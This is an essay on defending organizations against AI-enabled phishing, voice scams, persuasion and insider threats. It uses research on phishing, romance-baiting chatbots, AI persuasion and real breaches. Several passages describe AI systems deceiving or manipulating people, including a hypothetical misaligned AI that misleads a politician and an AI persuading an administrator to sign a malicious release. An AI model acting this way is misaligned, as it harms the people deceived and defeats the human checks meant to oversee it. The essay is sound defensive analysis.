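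Francia and colleagues had an AI model write personalized phishing emails for 180 American workers and asked whether they would open the link. The workers knew that the emails were simulated attacks. When an email mentioned only their workplace, they said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses. This rose to 43.0% when the email also included their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. These figures are survey answers, not click rates. At the German university, where AI-personalized emails arrived in real inboxes, about one recipient in ten clicked.

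The survey is more useful for explaining why a lure works. Correct details about someone's work made emails more credible, while wrong details gave them away, as when an email asked one participant for lesson plans he or she didn't write. Among responses other than opening the link, the share reporting the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personalized, and the share deleting it rose. If real employees behave this way, personalized attacks will weaken the reporting system that Lain and colleagues found useful.

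*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) likewise found that people judged AI-generated emails that drew on public Instagram posts less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers sent none of the emails to the people whose posts were used, so this result also covers only how suspicious the emails looked.

### AI conversations and phone calls

In a conversation, an attacker can answer the target's doubts, which a single email doesn't allow. The nearest thing to a measurement of what people do after talking to a deceptive AI comes from research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend a victim online for weeks and then steer them toward a fake investment. Building trust over weeks is partly persuasion, but it is still deception because the victim is wrong about who is writing.

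In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week. One of the two was an AI model set up to text like a person. When each partner made a request, 46% of the volunteers (about ten) complied with the AI and 18% (about four) with the human. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy. The study measured actual compliance, and it is more realistic than most because the participants did not suspect an AI. But the sample is tiny, and agreeing to a new friend's request during a study is very different from resetting an administrator's login.

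The large study of scam phone calls measures what people say they would do. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call made by a human or one of several AI voice systems. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest figure was 36%, for a call from someone posing as a relative in distress. Including "might" inflates these figures, but the lack of pressure from a live caller may lower them.

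The best AI voices scored about as well as human ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test, in which 22 people listened to 16 recordings and did barely better than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, though they felt fairly confident. Whether a voice sounds human matters less than how persuasive the caller seems, which Heiding and colleagues found was the strongest predictor of compliance. Teaching the help desk to listen for robotic speech would therefore focus on the wrong thing.

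They also estimate that a scammer who pays human callers American wages loses money, while several of the AI systems appear to make a profit. They see the present danger as cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. Help desks would therefore get more fraudulent calls. If an agent wrongly resets an account on 5% of these calls, 14 independent calls give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one reset. A human caller might get bored or worry that someone will recognize his voice, but an AI caller can use a new voice each time.

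### Sign-in that a fake page can't capture

Based on the hospital trial, its researchers recommended spending on technical measures instead of training. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* lists two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct domain.

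How well two-factor authentication protects against fake login pages depends heavily on the kind used. Many companies text a six-digit code to the employee's phone. A fake login page can ask for both the password and the code, and the attacker then enters them on the real site before the code expires.

Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this because the employee has no secret to type. When an employee registers with a site, the device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number *c*, called a challenge. The browser adds *d*, the domain of the page it is actually showing, and the device returns

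> signature = Sign(private key, *c*, *d*)

The site accepts the signature only if it matches the stored public key, *c* is the number the site just sent, and *d* is the site's own domain.

An employee who clicks on a lure may reach a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly misspelled address. The employee may not notice the misspelling, but the browser checks the exact domain. The device has no key for that domain, so it can't produce a signature. If the attacker did obtain one, it would contain the wrong domain and the real site would reject it. The attacker also can't reuse an old signature, because each login uses a new challenge.

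Passkeys are a much better answer to a 10% failure rate than trying to lower it to 8.3%. Even if people keep clicking, the fake page collects nothing that will sign the attacker in. A company can also finish the job by issuing passkeys to everyone who can reach the signing system, turning off passwords and texted codes for those accounts, and checking that no other way in remains. That check matters because a fake page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the old method instead.

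The protection covers only signing in. Malicious software on the administrator's laptop can take over a session after a genuine login. The administrator who approved a malicious release for someone posing as a senior engineer would also have signed in correctly with his own key.

### Account recovery and the help desk

When an employee loses a phone or breaks a security key, the company has to verify their identity without its usual method. If the help desk will issue a replacement to a convincing caller, an attacker can request a passkey of his own instead of defeating the employee's. By Schneier's rule for alternative attacks, the login is then no harder to defeat than the recovery process.

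An attacker seems to have broken into Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, in August 2023 by phoning its help desk. According to the lawsuit Clorox filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk, the caller claimed to be an employee, and agents reset that employee's password and two-factor authentication without checking who was calling. Clorox says the caller then took over the account of an IT security employee in the same way. The intrusion forced Clorox to take systems offline and process orders by hand, and the company put its losses at about $380 million.

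Cognizant disputed the blame in Clorox's complaint, saying that Clorox's own security was inept and that Clorox had hired it only for "a narrow scope of help desk services", not to manage cybersecurity. If both companies are right about each other, each had left the checking of callers to someone else. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a written procedure for verifying identity and that the agents didn't follow it. By that account, the route stayed open because an agent could skip the procedure.

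The phishing trials give little reason to expect much from more training for the agents, although the trials didn't include help-desk agents, who handle such requests for a living and might learn more. Calling the employee back on a number already on file is better, because the attacker must then also control that phone. The company also has to stop callers from changing the number first.

For the handful of accounts that can reach the signing key, the company can take the power to reset access away from the help desk altogether. Each administrator gets two hardware keys and keeps the spare in a safe. Anyone who loses both has to come to the office, where two colleagues who know them approve the replacement. The software refuses a reset from anyone else, so an attacker can't get one by calling the help desk, however often he calls or however convincing he sounds. An administrator who loses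 both keys while abroad will be locked out until he gets home, which a company can accept for five people but probably not for 20,000.

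## Persuasion by capable AI: changing what people are willing to do

Hardware keys and in-person key replacement stop an impostor from taking over an administrator's account, but they don't stop someone from persuading the real administrator to knowingly sign a malicious release.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person is free to examine. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion instead forcibly restricts the person's choices, as a threat does.

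By these definitions, the caller who fools the help desk is also a persuader, but he depends on a false identity, which the help desk can expose by calling back on the number on file. Suppose instead that an administrator has spent weeks talking to an AI, knows that it is an AI, and has come to believe that sabotaging the next release would prevent some greater harm. He signs in with his own key, has permission to sign releases, and says yes if the system asks whether he is sure. The malicious release goes out even though all of these checks work correctly.

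That administrator has become an insider without any bribe or threat. Nobody has tested whether an AI can turn someone into an insider this way. Experiments so far have tested whether an AI can change people's opinions and get small favors from them, which is easier.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint revised in November. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

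In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (some from world championships), and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

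The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. In the first two experiments, they moved opinions an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did, and no individual human matched that. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI systems they competed with.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. They also slowed some of the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters.

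| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. Judging by the figures, the restricted AI would still have beaten the uncoached debaters by about two points, but this comparison is less reliable because they took part in an earlier experiment. Speed and length therefore seem to explain most of the AI's lead over experts, though perhaps not all of it.

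The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI (Claude Opus 4.6) or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

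Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

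### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, examined what makes AI persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

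Personalizing messages to the listener added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive. Using it raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An attacker therefore doesn't need the largest model or the cooperation of the company that owns it.

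Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, with 30% of claims inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

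False claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Telling one model to make up information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Models that make many claims in quick succession seem to get more of them wrong without listeners noticing. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the other party had lied. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes another experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. A defense that relies on administrators to spot bad arguments therefore looks weak.

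The number of claims also accounts for much of the AI's lead over the debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

All of this concerns opinions, and actions seem to work differently, according to Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a roughly seven-minute conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

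Arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act gave 21.2 points, starting with a small request and building up gave 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies gave 23.7. The signature results are more relevant to attacks, because an attacker who wants an administrator to sign a file doesn't need to change the administrator's opinion of it.

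### From a petition to a signing key

None of these experiments asked anyone to break an employer's rules, so they differ most from a real attack in how much the person being persuaded stands to lose. Someone who signs a petition or gives away a £1 bonus loses almost nothing, while an administrator who signs a malicious release could lose his job or go to prison. The results must therefore overstate how often an AI would persuade the administrator, and a simple model gives an idea of how much.

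Suppose that people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, that a person acts if his willingness exceeds some threshold, and that a conversation moves everyone the same distance toward it. If the threshold is *z* standard deviations above the average and the conversation moves people by *δ* standard deviations, then

> Pr(a person acts) = 1 − Φ(*z* − *δ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve below *x*. Raising the share of people who sign a petition from 40% to 60%, about the size of the larger measured effect with an invented starting point, takes a *δ* of about 0.51. Now suppose that one administrator in 1,000 would sign a malicious release if someone simply asked. The same *δ* would raise his chance of agreeing from 0.1% to about 0.49%, an increase of 0.39 percentage points instead of 20.

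This is less reassuring about the company than about any one administrator. With five administrators, the chance that at least one agrees rises from 0.5% to 2.4%, which is above a tolerance of 1%. If two of the five have to agree independently, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The true *δ* is probably smaller when prison is a possibility, but nobody has measured it. An AI can also look for an administrator with a grievance, or with strong views about what the company does, who starts much closer to the threshold. In the petition experiments, the effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

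The participants had also agreed to talk for pay. An administrator can ignore a stranger's message, so again the experiments overstate the danger. The petition researchers suspect that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside a paid survey. This obstacle matters less for a help-desk agent, whose job is to talk to whoever calls. It hardly matters for an employee who works with an AI assistant all day, because an assistant that is the attacker, or that an attacker controls, is already talking to the employee.

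Most participants also heard only one side. An administrator has colleagues who would tell him he was about to do something mad, which should make him harder to persuade if he talks to them.

Longer contact, by contrast, could make an attacker more persuasive than the experiments suggest. An attacker may have months, whereas the experiments mostly measured conversations of under 15 minutes between strangers. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, and a record of good advice could build trust that a stranger lacks, though the debater study lists repeated conversation as still untested. The only week-long trial, by Gressel and colleagues, is too small to support firm conclusions.

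The same researchers' interviews with 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations are more informative about the effects of long contact. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, while the rest handled management and took the money. Criminals presumably wouldn't pay for all that conversation if a single message worked as well. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which shows that people can be led to act against their own interests on a large scale. However, these victims believe they are making a good investment, whereas an administrator who knowingly helps an attacker is not deceived in this way.

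It isn't clear whether the subject matter makes people easier or harder to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The effects differed between subjects and between countries, so a result about British politics may not apply to people who work in a server room. They also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a company that screened conversations for such tactics could easily miss the dangerous conversations.

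### Is there a ceiling?

The strongest version of the worry is that a capable AI could persuade any human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He devised a game to make the claim more believable. One player plays an AI locked in a box, the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk by text for two hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how one player gave in, even though the rules forbid real bribes and threats and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly.

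The AI box game shows that some people can talk some others into a decision they had meant to refuse, but it is little evidence that any gatekeeper could be persuaded. Nothing real is at stake, and the gatekeeper isn't allowed to stop listening, though a sensible guard would do that first. One player who commented on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* claims never to have lost as gatekeeper. Another would decide beforehand to answer every argument with the same refusal, and expects the two hours to be boring.

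An AI could more plausibly achieve extreme persuasion by earning someone's trust and shaping the information they see than by making a brilliant argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, imagines a politician whose AI adviser has been right for months, including times when he ignored it and regretted it. The AI then tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against him. His staff use the same AI, so their reports agree. When he asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows him the weakest of it. He has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the true ones that came before it. The essay argues only that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could convince them of anything at all, such as that 1 + 1 = 3.

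This argument assumes an AI that is very useful and controls much of what a person sees, but it doesn't assume superhuman rhetoric, so it is hard to dismiss with evidence from short chats. It is still only an account of how persuasion might work, and no measurements support it. It also applies better to the politician than to the administrator, because a sudden suggestion to sign an unreviewed file would stand out from the assistant's usual advice. An assistant that told him the file had already passed review would be a bigger problem, though that is plain deception.

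Sceptics expect much less. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think humans are already close to the limit of this kind of persuasion, and that much of the remaining variation is chance. They also object that subjects in persuasion tests give up little or nothing. In one such test, subjects could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, predicts that their forecast will prove wrong.

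The donation experiment hasn't done so yet, because giving £1 to Save the Children isn't against anyone's interests in the sense they mean. But the results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained humans were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI shouldn't have beaten championship debaters by six points or tripled the effect of professional fundraisers. The sceptics would have to say that self-interest makes the difference, and it might.

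The way the AI systems win is better evidence for a ceiling. The debater study plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, adding another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in total. At the same density, that is well over 5,000 words, which would take some 20 minutes to read in a conversation that lasts 14. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 paper also raises the possibility of hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

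So I expect gains in how far an AI can shift opinions in one short conversation to flatten out. That doesn't settle much about the signing key, because the number of claims didn't drive actions in the petition experiments. A limit on how much people can read may therefore not limit what an AI can get them to do, and it wouldn't apply to trust that builds up over months. The claim that an AI could defeat any gatekeeper remains unsupported, but an attacker doesn't need an AI that can. If persuading any one of five administrators is enough, an AI that succeeds with one administrator in 200 already exceeds a company's 1% risk tolerance.

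### Limits on contact, speed and length

If AI persuades through long, fast, information-heavy conversation, a company can try to limit that conversation. The strictest limit is to allow no contact at all. The company can block outside messages on the machines that administrators use for signing, and take signature requests through a form with fixed fields and no free text, so that an AI has nowhere to write an argument. This causes little trouble when releases are routine, but it is a nuisance when something unusual happens and the developer needs to explain it. It also doesn't cover the administrator's own phone, on which he can still talk to anyone in the evening.

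Slowing an AI down is a milder measure, and the debater study is the only direct evidence for it. Limiting the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds reduced its effect from 13.9 points to 9.7. The restriction might do even less against requests for action, since these depend less on information. It also has to limit total contact, because an AI limited to 12 claims per conversation can make 36 in three conversations.

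These limits would greatly slow down employees who use an AI assistant in their work. An engineer who asks it 100 questions a day would spend more than two and a half hours waiting for replies, and each reply would be too short to hold much code. A company could wipe the assistant's memory between sessions to stop it from building a relationship with the engineer, but then the engineer would have to explain the project again every morning. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that people who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than people who don't, and may lose out to them. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to drop these limits first.

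Screening the conversation instead hasn't worked well so far, though it would be cheaper. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used safety filters, and the filters caught none of them, because each message looks like ordinary friendliness. The attacker's own AI may refuse to help, but he would then choose a model that complies. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Labeling messages as AI-written is no better, since research cited in the debater study found that it didn't make them less persuasive.

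Limits on the decision look more promising than limits on the conversation. One commenter on the box game would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other smart people. A compulsory wait before release enforces the delay but not the consultation. The measured effects of persuasion faded over months, but nobody has measured how much they fade overnight, and the AI can resume the conversation in the morning.

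Asking other people probably helps more. A commenter on *I think for a superintelligence it would be a piece of cake* argues that a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. The two-administrator rule uses the same idea, but the 0.02% figure holds only if the two decide independently. If both consult the same AI, or the first administrator persuades the second, the chance of persuading both could be close to the chance of persuading one. The company would do better to choose a second approver from another team who uses a different assistant or none, and who has to check the file against the release plan without hearing the first administrator's reasons. The drawback is that each release then takes up the time of someone who knows the code less well.

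## Insiders: people who turn legitimate access against its purpose

An insider is someone who knowingly misuses legitimate access, such as an administrator who signs a malicious release because an AI talked him into it. Von der Assen and colleagues also include people who do harm unintentionally, but deceived employees need different defenses from dishonest ones.

Insiders come to misuse their access in four ways, and a company has different chances of stopping each:

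- An employee who acts alone has his own motive, such as ambition or a grievance. Nobody recruits him, so there is no approach for anyone to report.
- A bribed employee works for an outsider, who first had to find him and make an offer. Anyone who receives such an offer can report it.
- A coerced employee acts because someone is threatening him or his family. Better pay won't help, though a safe way to report the threat might.
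- An infiltrator takes the job in order to misuse it, often under a false identity. The best time to stop him is before he starts.

### What access control checks

An access-control system answers requests. In its simplest form it is a function:

> allow(person, action, object) = yes or no

The person's purpose isn't one of the inputs. If a support agent opens a customer's record on Monday to answer a question and opens it again on Tuesday to sell the contents, all three inputs are the same, so any rule that allows the first access also allows the second.

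A company can add access checks related to purpose, such as letting agents open a customer's record only while that customer has an open request. This would stop agents from browsing the whole database, but a dishonest agent could still photograph every record he opens for a legitimate reason. Each further restriction comes closer to stopping honest agents from doing their jobs.

### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

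On May 11, 2025, an unknown attacker emailed the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, claimed to have its customers' data, and demanded money to keep quiet. In a filing with the US securities regulator four days later, Coinbase (2025) said the attacker had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the data from systems they needed for their work. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people as affected.

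Access control limited the damage. The agents could see names, addresses, identity documents and account balances, but they had no access to passwords, private keys or customers' money. The attacker therefore needed a second step. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* explains that criminals use such details to sound credible when they try to persuade customers to move their funds. This route combined bribery with social engineering, since the bribes paid for the research stage.

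Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom but estimated that repairs and repayments to deceived customers would cost $180 million to $400 million, or $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected.

In the months before the email, Coinbase's monitoring caught support workers opening data without a business need, and the company fired them immediately. It concluded only after the email that these cases belonged to one campaign. The Maine notice dates the breach to December 26, 2024 and its discovery to May 11, more than four months later.

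Firing a bribed agent doesn't stop the briber from approaching others. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), Coinbase said the attackers had been approaching its overseas agents. An unnamed source told Fortune (2025) that the same hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

### An engineer who copied Google's files

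Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, seems to have acted without a bribe. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence at his trial in January 2026. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account. The pages described the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains large AI models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

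The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he did so because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes an earlier order in which the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. As far as the court has established, he was an employee acting for himself. Ding is appealing the theft convictions.

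A company that looks only for foreign agents could easily miss someone like Ding. Monitoring where files go is more promising. His job gave him a reason to read confidential files, but it's hard to think of a reason to upload them to a personal account, and software can monitor for such uploads.

He also got around a simpler check, the office badge reader, which could not verify who was holding a badge. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China pitching his company, so that he would appear to be in the office.

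NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on September 1, 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Such a sentence may not deter an engineer who hopes to found a valuable company, though Ding has presumably also lost his career in the American technology industry. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

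### Remote workers under false names

North Korea has placed infiltrators in ordinary remote jobs on a large scale. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers, connecting from abroad, appeared to be in the United States.

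Login security doesn't stop an infiltrator hired under a false name, because the company itself issued them the account. A passkey confirms that the same device is signing in as before, but it can't verify the employee's name.

These workers mostly wanted salaries. But in another case that the Justice Department announced in June 2025, someone overseas used a remote worker's access to take export-controlled data from a California defense contractor.

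An infiltrator who wanted the signing key would have to become one of the five administrators, which could take years of good work. The company can make this much harder by checking the documents and past employers of candidates for those five jobs, and by requiring them to appear in person, where it gives them their hardware keys. Doing the same for thousands of remote staff would cost far more, and it wouldn't catch a spy who applies under his own name.

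### Why most alarms are false

A company that can't keep every insider out may try to detect them by their behavior. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, one of whom is malicious, and a detector that flags 99% of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The expected number of false alarms is 4,999 × 0.01, or about 50. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged employee is malicious is

> Pr(malicious, given a flag) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 49.99) ≈ 1.9%

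So only about one alarm in 51 is true, even though the detector sounds excellent. The trouble is the base rate, meaning how rare malicious employees are to begin with. A perfect detection rate would hardly change the result, but fewer false alarms would:

| Honest employees wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 66% |

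A second detector with the same error rates could also raise the share to 66% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they probably wouldn't be. For example, an honest engineer who works all night before a deadline and downloads far more than usual will look suspicious to both.

If the company runs the first detector every month, it gets about 600 false alarms a year. It can't fire people because of an alarm, and accusing 50 honest employees for each guilty one might give some of them the grievance the company was looking for. An easy, discreet second check makes more sense. At Coinbase, it would be useful to check whether the customer had asked for anything that required the agent to open the record.

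If the company monitored only the five administrators, the detector would wrongly flag one of them only about once in 20 runs, so the company could investigate every alarm properly. Each alarm would be no more reliable, though, since a flagged administrator would still have only a 2% chance of being malicious if administrators are as honest as everyone else.

Checking signatures against the list of planned releases largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a signature that matches no planned release is suspicious regardless of who made it.

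### Two-person approval

Two-person approval means an attacker who relies on insiders must bribe two people instead of one, and each person he approaches may report him.

Outsiders who try to recruit an insider risk being reported, as happened at Tesla in 2020. A Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee at its Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. According to the US criminal complaint, which does not name the company, the employee told his employer and then helped the FBI record further meetings. Agents arrested Kriuchkov that August, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

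An attacker's risk of being reported grows with each person he approaches, as it does with each phishing email he sends. If each person has an independent 30% chance of reporting him, the risk is 30% after one approach, 51% after two, and 83% after five. An attacker who needs two recruits must approach at least two people, and more if anyone refuses.

Refusals can be included by supposing that each person accepts with probability *a*, reports him with probability *r*, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. If the attacker approaches people one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, then

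> Pr(recruits *m* people before any report) = (*a* / (*a* + *r*))ᵐ

The formula leaves out quiet refusals because they only send him on to the next person. At *a* = 10% and *r* = 30%, he has a 25% chance of getting one recruit but only a 6% chance of getting two. The formula assumes that he never runs out of people, and with only five administrators to try, the chances fall to about 23% and 4%. Requiring two recruits instead of one is a large improvement, but 4% is still above a tolerance of 1%.

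The attacker also chooses whom to approach, and this can undo much of the benefit. Suppose he can pick people who accept 40% of the time and report him 10% of the time. He then has an 80% chance of getting one recruit before anyone reports him, and a 64% chance of getting two. An AI that has chatted with employees for months before suggesting anything improper might be a good judge of who would accept.

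The Tesla case shows that an employee may turn down a very large bribe, but one case is weak evidence about *r*. The public hears about employees who report a bribe and insiders who get caught, but rarely about those who refuse quietly or take the money and get away with it. A company can try to raise *r* by making bribes easy to report and paying well for reports. Coinbase offered $20 million for information leading to the attacker's arrest and conviction, but only after the theft.

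Two-person approval suits rare, serious actions, such as signing a release. It would have worked poorly at Coinbase's support desk, where agents open customer records all day and would have needed a colleague to approve each one. It would also have worked poorly for the reading that was part of Ding's job, though a company could require a second approval to export files in bulk.

The rule also fails when two honest people approve the same false information. In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several approvers saw a false display. The attacker doesn't have to bribe the approvers, so they have no bribe attempt to report. The second approver adds much more protection by checking the file on a separate machine that gets its information from a different source.

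### A formal proof with an insider in it

The seL4 proof does not cover whether the people who use the system are honest. Kammüller and Kerber (2020) include a dishonest person in a formal model in *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security*. Isabelle is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the framework adds people, places and rules about who may do what.

On March 24, 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks. Crew members outside could open the door with an emergency code after 30 seconds, but anyone in the cockpit could block the code by switching the door to "lock". The copilot kept the captain out with this switch, which was meant to stop hijackers.

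The model has three places (cabin, door and cockpit) and three crew members (a pilot, a copilot and a flight attendant). It also has an insider called Eve, who can do anything the copilot can do. In its very simple account of how people become insiders, someone can reach the "tipping point" if he has at least one motive, such as money or revenge, and is in any state of mind other than happy. Kammüller and Kerber leave it to psychologists to judge anyone's actual state of mind, and their proofs assume that Eve has reached the tipping point.

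They first proved that the attack was possible. A short series of permitted steps leads from a normal flight to a state in which the pilot is in the cabin, the door is locked and Eve can bring the plane down.

They then added the rule that many airlines introduced after the crash, which requires two people in the cockpit at all times. An earlier version of their model had seemed to show that the rule worked, but in that version the rule meant that nobody could bring the plane down unless two people were in the cockpit. The model therefore treated a copilot alone behind a locked door as harmless, even though real aircraft controls don't require a second person.

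In the later model, people can move around, but no one can leave the cockpit unless three people are in it, so the flight attendant has to come in before the pilot goes out. Kammüller and Kerber proved by induction that, under this rule, every permitted step leaves at least two people in the cockpit.

They still couldn't prove that Eve was unable to crash the plane. Nothing in the model said that a second person's presence would stop her. They had to add this as an assumption, which they call foe control:

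> If anyone in the cockpit is not the insider, the insider cannot bring the plane down.

The proof holds under that assumption. There are always two people in the cockpit and only one insider, so at least one person is honest, and by assumption that person stops the attack. The proof shows that the rule keeps an honest person in the cockpit, but it assumes that a flight attendant could stop a determined copilot in time. A second insider would also defeat this argument, though the framework can represent insiders who work together.

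Two-person approval of signatures needs a weaker assumption than a two-person rule in a cockpit. One pilot can crash a plane while someone else is watching, but a signing system can require both approvals before it produces a signature. An honest administrator can therefore stop a malicious file by withholding his approval, without overpowering anyone, as long as he recognizes that the file is malicious.

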